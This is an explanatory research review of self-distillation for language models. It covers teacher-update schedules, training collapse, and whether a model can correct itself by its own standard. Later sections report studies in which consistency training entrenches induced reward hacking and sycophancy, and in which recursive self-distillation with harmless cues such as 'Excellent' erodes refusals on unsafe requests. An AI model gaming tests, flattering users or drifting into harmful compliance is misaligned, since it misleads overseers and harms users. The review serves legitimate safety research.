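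Liu, Fang and colleagues found that excessive entropy can be a problem too. In their OPSD runs, the student's entropy rose above the teacher's early in training and stayed there, which they call entropy overshoot. They attribute this to a teacher whose guidance fits the student's text poorly, and to a forward KL that spreads out the student's probabilities without pulling them back. The second explanation can't be complete, because in the three-token example the student is more spread out than the teacher and the forward KL concentrates it. Clipping may be part of the explanation, since it reverses that update. Averaging may also contribute, since the trained student in the example with "wait" has an entropy of 0.95 nats, compared with 0.52 for either teacher.

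Their fix switches to the reverse KL wherever the student is more uncertain than the teacher, gives more weight to tokens where the two differ most in uncertainty, and replaces the reference solution with a similar solved problem. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.9% with it, compared with 44.6% in their OPSD run. Changing only the context gave 46.0% and changing only the loss gave 48.4%, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

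Training can also fail outright. *Learning from the Self-future* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts OPSD to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over many steps. The teacher sees a quarter of the tokens that the student has yet to fill in, taken from the student's own finished answer. The student makes up to eight attempts at each problem and stops when one is correct, so the method still relies on an external check of the answer.

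Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.0% to 81.0% with the reverse KL and to 77.9% with the forward KL. But in some settings performance collapsed after its peak, and Luo and colleagues suspect that the reverse KL had narrowed the model's predictions too far. Without clipping, accuracy began to collapse around step 150 and was down to 69.4% by step 500, below where it started. The 81.0% comes from the best of the checkpoints they tested every 25 steps, so a developer who trained to the end could get a much worse model.

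### An older theory of self-distillation

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) give an exact theory of self-distillation without extra context for a simpler case, regression, where a function is fitted to numerical data. The first function is fitted to the original data, with a penalty that favours smooth functions. Each later function is fitted to the previous one's outputs at the same inputs, with the same kind of penalty. They prove that every round suppresses the less smooth components of the fit more strongly than the smooth ones. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but further rounds remove real structure, and eventually the function collapses to zero.

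Suppose each round multiplies a smooth component by 0.9 and a rough one by 0.5, and both start at 1. After three rounds, the smooth component is 0.73 and the rough one is 0.13. If the rough one was mostly noise, the fit has improved. After 20 rounds, little remains of either component. The smooth one has fallen to 0.12, just as θ did in the one-weight loop with c = 0.8.

This result doesn't carry over directly to a teacher with extra context. In regression, the original data are used only in the first round, and every later target is a weakened copy of an earlier fit. In OPSD, the teacher's prompt includes a reference solution at every step, so the target contains information that the student's own outputs lack. If the teacher and student share weights, the student stops changing when the context no longer alters the predictions, and nothing in the proof implies that the predictions are zero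 at that point. If the teacher is frozen, there are no successive rounds of copying. The proof also assumes fixed inputs, whereas a language model changes the text it trains on as it learns. Its predictions can still narrow, but the direction of the change depends on the teacher's context as well as on any preference for simpler functions.

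## How often should the teacher be updated?

With a frozen teacher, as in OPSD, the target never reflects what the student has learned since training began. Updating the teacher, as SDPO and SDFT usually do, brings both the student's improvements and its errors into the target. In the main options below, θ is the student's weights, φ is the teacher's weights, and the subscript is the training step.

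| Schedule | Teacher's weights after step t |
|---|---|
| Frozen | φ_t = φ_0 |
| Hard refresh | φ_t = θ_t if t is a multiple of M, otherwise φ_{t−1} |
| Moving average | φ_t = (1 − α)φ_{t−1} + αθ_t |
| Gated refresh | φ_t = θ_t if there is evidence of progress, otherwise φ_{t−1} |

Here α is the student's share of the average at each step, which is 1 − τ in the earlier notation. If M or α is 1, the teacher always has the student's current weights. ReFAT also uses hard refreshes, one every four steps, but they update a direction instead of a whole network.

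*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) credits hard refresh to *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih and colleagues, 2015). In that paper's method, deep Q-learning, a network estimates the future reward from each possible action. It is trained toward temporal-difference targets, which change at every update if they are computed with the network being trained. Mnih and colleagues therefore computed the targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network, and copied the trained weights into it only at intervals.

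### What a slow teacher and a fast one do

Suppose the student and teacher have one weight each, and the teacher's extra context always raises its prediction by 1. The target is then φ + 1, where φ is the teacher's weight. The student starts at 0 and moves halfway to its target at each step. Suppose also that a bad batch adds an error to the student's weight just after a teacher update. The last column gives the share of that error that becomes permanent.

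| Teacher | Student after 100 steps | Student after 300 steps | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Hard refresh, M = 50 | 2 | 6 | 2% on average, at most 50% |
| Moving average, α = 0.04 | 4.7 | 12.4 | 3.8% |
| Hard refresh, M = 1 | 50 | 150 | 50% |

Updating the teacher more often lets the student move further from where it started, but makes the target worse at correcting the student's errors. If the best value for the student is 4, a frozen teacher keeps it at 1, while refreshing the teacher every 50 steps brings the student to 4 by step 200 and then past it. However, a frozen teacher corrects any error completely, because its target doesn't depend on the student. When the teacher is refreshed every step (M = 1), it copies half the error one step later, and the target includes that half from then on.

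A teacher updated by moving average picks up the same small share of every error the student makes. With hard refresh, where the teacher is periodically replaced by a copy of the student, the teacher picks up almost nothing of most errors because the student has time to recover before the next copy. But it can pick up half of an error that occurs just before a refresh.

### Twelve schedules over 100 steps

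Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 undergraduate chemistry questions with four options each, and tested it on 210 others. Their method closely follows SDPO. The model attempts each question four times, and the teacher's prompt includes a different, successful attempt where possible. The appendix to *When Should the Teacher Move?* describes this privileged context, although Robert and Qader write that the teacher had none. The test score is the share of correct answers over 16 attempts per question.

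| Teacher | Average age of teacher's weights, in steps | Test score after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 0 | None (run stopped) |
| M = 2 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| M = 3 | 1 | 0.673 |
| M = 4 | 1.5 | 0.656 |
| M = 5 | 2 | 0.653 |
| M = 8 | 3.5 | 0.596 |
| M = 10 | 4.5 | 0.669 |
| M = 20 | 9.5 | 0.629 |
| M = 50 | 24.5 | 0.755 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 9 | 0.645 |
| Moving average, α = 0.04 | 24 | 0.713 |
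| Frozen | Rises throughout | 0.697 |

With M = 1, sequence length passed 8,000 tokens at step 10, and Guo and colleagues stopped the run at step 16. With M = 2, the average response grew from about 2,600 tokens to 6,700 between steps 87 and 88, and the final score was below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

Guo and colleagues attribute the success of M = 50 to its isolation periods, the stretches between refreshes when the student's errors can't reach the teacher. The teacher's greater age could also explain the result, so they compared it with a moving average of about the same age. After a hard refresh, the teacher's weights are 0 steps old, then 1, and so on up to M − 1, which averages (M − 1)/2, or 24.5 for M = 50. A moving average gives weight α(1 − α)ᵏ to the student from k steps earlier, so its average age is (1 − α)/α, or 24 for α = 0.04. M = 50 scored 0.755 and the moving average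 scored 0.713, so average age alone doesn't explain the difference.

The ages match only over a long training run. A moving average starts from the original weights, and after t steps its average age is 24 × (1 − 0.96^t). Over the first 100 steps, this averages about 18, compared with 24.5 for hard refresh. Teachers of the same average age can also move the student by different amounts. In the one-weight example, the moving average moved the student more than twice as far in 100 steps as hard refresh with M = 50 did.

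The rest of the table gives little support to isolation. M = 20 and α = 0.1 also have nearly equal ages, and there the moving average did slightly better. M = 3 did better than M = 8, 10 or 20, so scores don't rise steadily with M. Guo and colleagues report only one run of each schedule. If the differences between M = 3 and M = 20 are noise, noise can reach 0.08, nearly twice the gap between M = 50 and its moving average. If they are real, longer isolation often made the result worse. In the M = 50 run, only the refresh at step 50 came early enough to affect the score much.

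### Collapse in longer runs

Over 300 steps, M = 50 went from the best schedule to the worst. Its score peaked at 0.744 at step 187, fell to zero at step 189 and never recovered. Guo and colleagues blame the refresh at step 150, which copied the student when its entropy was about twice its usual level. The moving average with α = 0.04 didn't collapse, but its score declined from a peak of 0.798 to 0.713 as its entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0.

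Their remedy, consolidation-gated teacher refresh (CGTR), copies the student into the teacher only if three conditions hold. The software checks them every five steps:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
2. The average training reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last refresh.
3. The longest sequence in the last five steps is at most 3.2 times the average length.

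In the chemistry run, CGTR refreshed the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the third refresh was 0.844, so a fourth refresh required a reward above 0.894, which the student never reached. The teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, and the test score rose from 0.752 to 0.806.

The reward gate guarantees that refreshes eventually stop. The reward can't exceed 1, and each refresh raises the requirement by more than 0.05, so a run that starts with a reference level of 0.5 can have at most nine refreshes. The gate also makes the schedule depend on outside information, because the reward comes from an answer key. In the one-weight example with a best value of 4, such a gate would stop the refreshes once the student passed 4 and its reward began to fall.

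Guo and colleagues then removed one gate at a time, and also tried two frozen teachers.

| Teacher, 300 steps on chemistry | Refreshes | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGTR | 3 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| CGTR without the 30-step minimum | 12 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| CGTR without the reward gate | 6 | 0.781 | 0 |
| CGTR without the length gate | 4 | 0.792 | 0.771 |
| Hard refresh, M = 50 | 6 | 0.744 | 0 |
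| Moving average, α = 0.04 | Every step | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Original model, frozen | 0 | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| Teacher from step 100 of M = 50, then frozen | None after step 100 | 0.768 | 0.765 |

Training collapsed without the reward gate, but removing the minimum interval between teacher refreshes only lowered the score. Checking for progress therefore seems to have done more to prevent collapse than enforcing a minimum interval, although refreshes were still 25 steps apart on average without the minimum.

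The last row is the best evidence for Guo and colleagues' explanation of the M = 50 collapse, because that run had no refresh at step 150 or later and didn't collapse. But it doesn't show that the gates chose good moments to refresh, since CGTR may have succeeded mainly because it stopped refreshing. A run with fixed refreshes at steps 45, 85 and 130 and none afterwards would still depend on knowing good times in advance. Testing a range of such timetables could separate the two explanations. Guo and colleagues tested only one time to freeze the teacher, and acknowledge that others might do better.

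The collapse is repeatable. Over three seeds each on chemistry and biology, M = 50 collapsed in all six runs, between steps 120 and 230, while the moving average and CGTR never collapsed. CGTR's average final score on chemistry was 0.805, compared with 0.711 for the moving average, with standard deviations of about 0.01. The frozen teachers had one run each.

Guo and colleagues tested the same thresholds on three other tasks. The table gives final scores, with the best score during each run in brackets.

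| Task | M = 50 | Moving average, α = 0.04 | CGTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0 (0.744) | 0.713 (0.798) | 0.806 (0.809) |
| Biology | 0 (0.560) | 0.471 (0.569) | 0.485 (0.573) |
| Physics | 0.670 (0.702) | 0.660 (0.728) | 0.703 (0.735) |
| Tool use | 0.467 (0.612) | 0.481 (0.641) | 0.536 (0.643) |

CGTR finished first on every task, but its lead on biology was smaller than one question on the 50-question test. Training with M = 50 didn't collapse on physics or tool use, so whether training collapses depends on the task as well as the schedule. Guo and colleagues give no results for a frozen teacher on the three added tasks.

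The best scores of CGTR and the moving average differ by at most 0.011 on any task. The choice between them mostly affected how far the model's score fell after its best checkpoint, and with CGTR it still fell by 0.09 on biology and 0.11 on tool use. A developer who tests often on labelled questions and keeps the best checkpoint would gain much less from CGTR than one who keeps the final checkpoint.

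### Frozen and moving teachers elsewhere

Robert and Qader conclude that a frozen teacher soon becomes outdated, while one that follows the student too closely absorbs its drift. They call for a systematic comparison and say SDPO's is the only one so far that uses privileged context. Several other papers also compare frozen, copied or averaged teachers in that setting, though mostly as side experiments and without a gated refresh.

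Most of these studies found that the student's current weights make a poor teacher. Hübotter and colleagues trained SDPO on programming problems with three seeds. The best accuracy up to step 90 was 36.1% with the current weights, 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 49.3% with a moving average at α = 0.01. A teacher that combined the current model with the original reached 50.6%. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 1.6 points, so the moving average's advantage over the frozen teacher could be due to chance. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training diverged with the current weights, but unlike in the SDPO experiment, a moving average clearly beat a frozen teacher. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains a model to handle private information appropriately, reports the same pattern.

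Freezing the teacher can work better when the original model already has the desired behaviour. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's safe behaviour in widely used languages as the target for other languages. A frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability. Updating the teacher as a moving average with α = 0.01 reduced general ability, and α = 0.05 severely damaged both safety and general ability.

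*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent test of isolation. Its experiments used SDPO to train on mathematics and averaged accuracy over five tests. One teacher was a moving average of the student's weights with α = 0.05. Another stayed frozen for ten steps at a time, then moved 40% of the way to the student. The moving average also replaces about 40% of its old weights in ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40), and the weights in both teachers are about 19 steps old on average.

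| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.4% |
| Frozen | 71.9% |
| Moving average, α = 0.05 | 65.3% |
| 40% of the way to the student every 10 steps | 71.8% |
| Full copy of the student every 10 steps | 72.9% |

Keeping the teacher fixed between updates raised accuracy by 6.5 points, which is stronger evidence for isolation than the chemistry sweep. But the result only matched that of a frozen teacher, and full copies added just one more point. On tool use, a frozen teacher did better than the moving-average teachers.

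When Wang and colleagues trained a model on four subjects in turn, freezing the teacher wasn't enough to protect earlier skills. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 56% after the first stage to 34% by the end. When the teacher was instead updated with α = 0.05, the model collapsed after the third stage.

*VISD* (2026), which studies reasoning about video, found the opposite of Wang and colleagues' result. Updating the teacher by moving average gave a higher final reward than replacing it with a full copy every ten steps. The full copies produced larger gradients and a sharper disturbance late in training. A hard refresh changes the target suddenly, and on some tasks this disruption may outweigh the benefit of isolation.

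The best α also varies widely. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), which trains an image generator, α = 0.001 worked best, α = 0.1 badly damaged the images, and a frozen teacher levelled off at a lower score. A developer can't simply copy a value of α or M from another paper, because the student may change much more per step in one setup than in another.

### When a refresh at every step works

One large result contradicts the warning against fast teachers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with verified solutions in the teacher's prompt. They also trained it on shorter, correct rewrites of its own answers. The table gives each schedule's best average accuracy on four contests, from one run per schedule.

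| Teacher | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 41.0% |
| Hard refresh, M = 30 | 60.0% |
| Hard refresh, M = 20 | 63.3% |
| Hard refresh, M = 10 | 63.5% |
| Moving average, α = 0.3 | 65.0% |
| Moving average, α = 0.7 | 65.4% |
| Hard refresh, M = 1 | 66.0% |

The differences among the last three rows are too small to rank them from single runs, but the frozen teacher scored far lower. The rewrites don't explain the gap, because without them accuracy was 65.8% with a refresh at every step and 48.0% with a frozen teacher.

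Much of the gain probably came from restoring long reasoning, which the model could already do. Yin and colleagues switched it off, and in that mode the model scored 19.5% before training. With long reasoning switched on, the original model scored 62.1%. Training increased the average answer from about 3,900 to 17,600 tokens.

A frozen teacher is poorly suited to training a student to reconsider wrong answers. Yin and colleagues showed such a teacher the correct solution and had it score wrong answers. At the end of a wrong answer, it assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping there. Where reconsideration began, it assigned only 22% to the word that introduced it, such as "wait". When they updated the teacher at every step, it came to favour reconsidering as the student did, which further strengthened the student's habit.

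The same feedback can weaken a useful habit. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. A moving-average teacher with α = 0.05 shortened the model's answers and reduced its accuracy more than a frozen teacher did. The paper's explanation is that the student learns to sound more confident, which then makes the teacher more confident. In both studies, updating the teacher amplified the change already under way, which was useful in the other study but reduced accuracy in this one.

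This doesn't fully explain why M = 1 succeeded for Yin and colleagues but failed within ten steps for Guo and colleagues, since answers got longer in both cases. The two studies also used different losses and learning rates. Yin and colleagues used forward KL, while Guo and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. When Yin and colleagues tried Jensen–Shannon divergence, their model reached only 18.0%, slightly below its score before training.

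M = 1 was also not reliably stable in Yin and colleagues' own experiments. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 26.9% at step 50 but fell to 1.5% at step 200, when its answers averaged about 32,000 tokens, the maximum allowed. The run without the rewrites fell to 1.5% sooner, by step 100, then partly recovered.

Yin and colleagues' teacher received a verified solution at every step, no matter how often its weights changed. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher instead receives a solution that reflects the consensus of the model's own attempts. When the teacher used the student's current weights, training collapsed within five steps. Every response reached the length limit without giving an answer, and the loss was exactly zero. Using a frozen copy of the model as the teacher kept training stable.

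## Is it circular for a model to define its own target?

Yin and colleagues gave their constantly updated teacher a verified solution, whereas training soon collapsed when such a teacher received only the model's own consensus. The contrast fits a common suspicion that a model can't correct itself by its own standard. The suspicion can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. The target depends only on the model and its inputs.
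2. Nothing in the loop carries outside information about what the developer wants.
3. An update moves the model toward the target, so it can remove an error only if the target doesn't contain the same error.

Training therefore can't correct an error that the model and its target share. This conclusion is narrower than the suspicion of circularity, because training could still correct errors that only the model makes. The loop might also add errors that neither had at the start.

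### The gauge that checks itself

Philosophers call a similar problem bootstrapping. In an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge is therefore right. After doing this many times, she has recorded no errors and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Most people think she has learned nothing about the gauge, even if it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes the general pattern as defending a source of belief with premises that come from that source.

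A probe can also get a perfect score on labels it produced itself. In the earlier example, a probe with the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives the harmful prompts scores of 0.2 and 1.8 and the harmless ones −0.4 and 2.4, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. But if the developer labels the prompts with this probe, using a cut-off of 1, and then tests the probe on those labels, it gets all four right.

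Stewart Cohen traced the problem to theories that let a source give knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. But requiring proof of reliability first leads to a regress, because checking one source requires another, which needs its own check. Developers who rely on human labels also end this regress at some point, by trusting the people who wrote the labels.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum doubts that circularity is always a fault, because our reasons for trusting perception come partly from perception itself. He objects instead to what he calls a no-lose investigation. Roxanne can work out before she begins that her readings may support the gauge but will never count against it. Titelbaum argues that an investigation that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. A developer who takes a falling loss as evidence that training succeeded is in the same position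 if the loss would also fall when training failed.

A model can fail some checks that use only its own outputs. If it contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, and we can tell this without an outside label. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency, partly because many failures are hard or impossible to detect without comparing the model's answers across different inputs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a related point about eyesight. We would notice if our vision were randomly unreliable, because it would give us masses of inconsistent beliefs, but we wouldn't notice if it were systematically unreliable.

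But training for consistency weakens the check. Titelbaum describes a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king then learns nothing from the tales, even if they are true. Similarly, if a developer trains a model until its answers agree, their agreement is no longer much evidence that they are right, because the training was designed to produce it.

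A training loop differs greatly from Roxanne's case because training changes the model, while reading the gauge leaves the gauge as it was. Roxanne's question is what she may believe about the gauge. Training may improve the model even if the loop gives the developer no reason to believe that it has, and whether the model does improve is an empirical question.

### How a loop can improve a model without new labels

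A model may contain knowledge that its answers don't show. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this hidden knowledge and tests for it by ranking possible answers with a score computed inside the model and with scores based on its outputs. In three language models, the internal ranking showed more knowledge than every external one, by an average of 40% in relative terms (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). A target taken from inside such a model could therefore correct its answers. But the right internal score is hard to find without labels. Contrast-consistent search, which tries to do this, was much less accurate than a probe fitted with labels.

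Extra context can also improve a model's answers. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) notes that feedback on an earlier attempt typically improves a model's response. When it does, a teacher with the feedback doesn't share the error of a student without it, so the argument's conclusion doesn't apply. This reply depends on the context being informative. A random phrase in the teacher's prompt would also make the teacher differ from the student, but there would be no reason to expect better answers.

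Errors that vary from answer to answer can average out. Suppose a model answers two-option questions. On 70% of the questions it picks the right option 60% of the time, and on the other 30% it does so only 40% of the time. The developer samples 25 answers to each question and uses the majority as the target.

| Questions | Single answer correct | Majority of 25 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on which the model leans the right way | 60% | 85% |
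| 30% on which it leans the wrong way | 40% | 15% |
| All | 54% | 64% |

Overall accuracy rises by ten points with no outside information about any question, but it falls by more than half on questions where the model tends toward the wrong answer. The loop both improves the model overall and reinforces its systematic errors, and a developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss the second effect.

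The premise that the loop contains no outside information conflicts with the view of Qiu and colleagues that the supervision comes from pretraining. They regard the whole process, from pretraining to the last update, as semi-supervised. Their proof about accuracy, however, still uses labels. It scores a set of answers by its accuracy on N labelled questions minus a penalty of

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

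where L is the number of bits needed to encode the answers under the pretrained model, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the model gives the set a probability of 1 in 1,024, then L is 10. With δ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.36 for 100 labels and 0.11 for 1,000. For ten labels it is above 1, so the guarantee is empty, and for none the formula gives no value at all. For training without any labels, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture instead of a proof.

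Pretraining provides information about what people write, which only partly matches what a developer wants. It can supply the correct answer to a school mathematics problem. But pretraining data contains both refusals and harmful instructions, so something else has to determine which of them the model should produce.

### Where outside information enters

That something else is an anchor in almost every method described so far, although the anchors differ in how much of the goal they specify.

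| Family | What comes from outside | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Image methods with two views | The images and the chosen distortions | Which shared features the network encodes |
| Recomputed refusal directions | Prompts sorted by harm, written refusals | Which difference between the sets the direction follows |
| Refitted probes | Labelled answers | What the model writes in place of harmful answers |
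| Clustering of images or speech | The recordings or images, the number of groups | What the groups represent |
| Searches for coherent labels | Pretraining, the logical form of the questions | Which coherent distinction the labels follow |
| Consistency training | The choice of the clean prompt | Whether the answer to the clean prompt is right |
| Self-other overlap | The pairs of prompts | Where the two activations meet |
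| Privileged context | A solution, feedback or a demonstration | How the student should reason without it |
| Gated teacher refresh | The reward, in addition to the context | Anything that the reward doesn't measure |

In consistency training, the anchor is easy to overlook because Gautam and colleagues need no written answer for most tasks, but a person still decides which prompt in each pair is clean. That choice determines the direction of training, and the model supplies everything else. If the developer swapped the two prompts in every jailbreak pair, the same procedure would train the model to answer the plain harmful request as it answers the jailbreak.

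In most families, then, something in the loop does carry outside information. The circularity argument therefore applies only to what the anchor does not determine. Two experiments from 2026 test this remaining concern, one with models that initially had a fault and the other with models that initially refused.

### When the model already has a fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani gave models a known fault and then measured whether consistency training made it better or worse. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, and induced four faults by fine-tuning:

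- Reward hacking, in which the model games a test, for example by writing code that works only for the known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful advice leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects.
- Sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- A spurious correlation, in which the model judges restaurant reviews partly by whether they mention ambiance.

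Five of the seven consistency methods have the faulty model write new training answers. For example, it may write several answers and keep the one to which it assigns the highest probability, revise its own draft, or keep only answers that agree across formats. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the results. The other two, ACT and BCT, use pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. The table's third column combines all seven methods.

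| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault decreased | Average change with ACT, in points | Average change with BCT, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The directions of the effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. The effects varied widely between runs, and one method's average effect on reward hacking is given as both 21.5 and 27.7 points by Africa and Mani. Their stated total of 602 runs is also 80 fewer than the counts in the table add up to, apparently because it leaves out half of the runs with ACT and BCT.

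Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually decreased, even though the model that wrote the targets had these faults and no one labelled the faulty answers. This seems to contradict the argument, but Africa and Mani explain the decrease by suggesting that these faults are brittle, meaning they change or disappear when the prompt or sampling method changes, while sycophancy is more stable. To support this, they compared the training answers that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote to the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where both followed a template of validation and praise. This fits their explanation, but it measures agreement between the two models, not how stable the fault is in either one.

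The results also conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with ACT and BCT. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that rarely flattered the user on a clean prompt, while the faulty models often showed the fault on clean prompts too. It isn't obvious how they could, since the clean prompt in the published example just asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with no proposed answer to agree with. Perhaps the model added praise anyway.

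Selecting among a model's own answers could in principle make a fault much worse. If 30% of answers are faulty and the model always scores them highest, the best of three is faulty 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If it always scores them lowest, that falls to 3%. In practice the scores were only weakly related to the fault, and fine-tuning on one random answer reduced reward hacking about as well as fine-tuning on the best of several. So Africa and Mani think that fine-tuning on self-written text explains most of the reductions, whichever answers the method selects.

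For sycophancy, the choice of answers seems to matter more. Sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points) when the model trained on its single most likely answer to each prompt, but rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its drafts before training. It also rose when an outside reward model chose the answers. This counts against blaming circularity alone, because an outside reward model can also favour sycophantic answers.

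Training before the loop also mattered. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama, but the change was −0.2 in versions already instruction-tuned with human feedback, even though Africa and Mani had induced the same fault in both. Outside information from earlier training can therefore still protect a model, as Qiu and colleagues' view would suggest.

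All these faults were artificial, and the experiments didn't include a model that hides its aims, a fault Africa and Mani expect to be stable, like sycophancy. Consistency training may also introduce faults the models didn't already have. Before the training, they scored almost zero (0.003) on StrongREJECT, which measures how much a model helps with harmful requests. Afterwards they averaged 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Part of the rise may come from better writing, since useless text also scores near zero.

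### When the model starts out refusing

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) give clearer evidence in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that a loop can produce harmful behaviour from safe answers. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, on 20 harmful prompts that both models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher was always the current model with a short cue added to its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher without seeing the cue. Two of the cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", had no harmful content and, before training, did not make the models more likely to help with harmful requests.

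The trained models were tested on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that doesn't include the training prompts. In the off-policy version, in which the teacher writes the answers, training with the cue "Excellent" raised the share of questions that Qwen3 answered from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4's share from 26% to 94%. In the on-policy version, in which the student writes the answers, the two models reached between 47% and 57% with the same cue. Qwen3 reached 73% with the cue "I like Owls". Scores on mathematics and instruction-following tests didn't fall.

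A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control. It left compliance about the same or lowered it, so repeated self-distillation doesn't always make a model less safe. The content of the cue matters in some way, although it would be hard to predict from the wording alone that "Excellent" would make a model so much less safe.

These figures are for the worst point in each run. Longer training eventually reduced the models to broken text, such as repetitions of the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded checkpoints at which more than 5% of answers were broken text, then picked the one that scored highest for harmful compliance on a separate set of questions. A developer who stopped at another point might therefore see a smaller effect. The control cue's low figures are more striking because they also come from the checkpoints with the most compliance.

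The prompts matter as well. Preliminary runs on randomly generated harmless prompts produced no misalignment, and harmless prompts alone caused it only when Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected them for that purpose. But adding random harmless prompts to the harmful ones didn't reliably prevent misalignment. With 15 harmless and 5 harmful prompts, off-policy training brought Qwen3 to 72% and Phi-4 to 90%, while on-policy training lowered Qwen3 to 14%.

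In a version closer to ordinary use, a simulated user was instructed to accept refusals and to react positively to whatever the model wrote. Compliance in Qwen3 rose to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. Once the model began to comply, the user praised that too. Such a user is outside the model but can't anchor it, because the user can't object to anything.

### What caused the change

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from using the model in training as its own teacher. Two comparisons show that the safe answers themselves didn't cause it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the first teacher's 20 answers slightly lowered compliance, and self-distillation from a frozen teacher didn't raise it. But the frozen teacher also kept supplying the same 20 answers, while the moving teacher generated new ones at every step. Testing a frozen teacher that generates new answers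 at every step would show whether the changing weights or the changing text caused the problem.

They hypothesize that the loop does this because the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, the student learns that change, and the updated teacher then adds another. They found that the trained model differed from the original mainly in the first tokens of its answers. Earlier research had suggested that safety training acts mostly on those tokens.

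Suppose the log-odds of starting with a refusal are 4, a probability of 98%, and the cue lowers them by 0.1. A student of a frozen teacher stops at 3.9 and still refuses 98% of the time. If the teacher takes on the student's weights after every round, and the student matches it fully each time, the log-odds fall to 0 after 40 rounds (a 50% refusal rate) and to −2 after 60 (12%).

This example assumes that the cue favours compliance from the start, which makes accumulation look simple. In the experiment, "Excellent" and "I like Owls" initially left refusal unchanged or made it more common. Adding up their original effect would give a model that refuses at least as often as before. Their effect must therefore have changed as the model changed, perhaps because unfamiliar opening words led to answers that safety training had never covered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test this explanation,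 for example by holding the first tokens fixed.

The effect was larger in larger models. Compliance fell in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 points in the largest (32 billion). Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that larger models respond more strongly to a cue, which gives the loop more to amplify.

The loop weakened a protection that had been working and exposed behaviour that came from pretraining, so "entrenchment" describes the result poorly. Before training, both models complied with some requests on SORRY-Bench but with none of the training prompts, and fine-tuning on their answers to those prompts made them slightly safer. In that sense, the harmful behaviour was new, although the model was already capable of it. The original argument doesn't predict this, because it concerns errors already in the target, and here the first targets were safe.

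### Which kinds of circularity do harm

Circularity does little harm when the model's errors are scattered or unstable, or when the anchor covers the part of the goal that the model gets wrong. It does harm in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Entrenchment occurs when the model makes a stable error and the target repeats it. Keeping the target fixed doesn't help. In Africa and Mani's experiments, sycophancy rose even though most of the methods used labels that were written before the final round of training and never changed. Someone outside the loop has to recognise the error and correct it, preferably before the loop begins.

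A target is underdetermined when several kinds of behaviour satisfy it equally well. Critics raised this objection to contrast-consistent search, because many distinctions besides truth satisfy its loss. It also applies to a cue like "Excellent", which doesn't specify an answer to anything. Solving the problem requires information about cases where the behaviours differ, since more labels that fit all of them wouldn't help distinguish between them.

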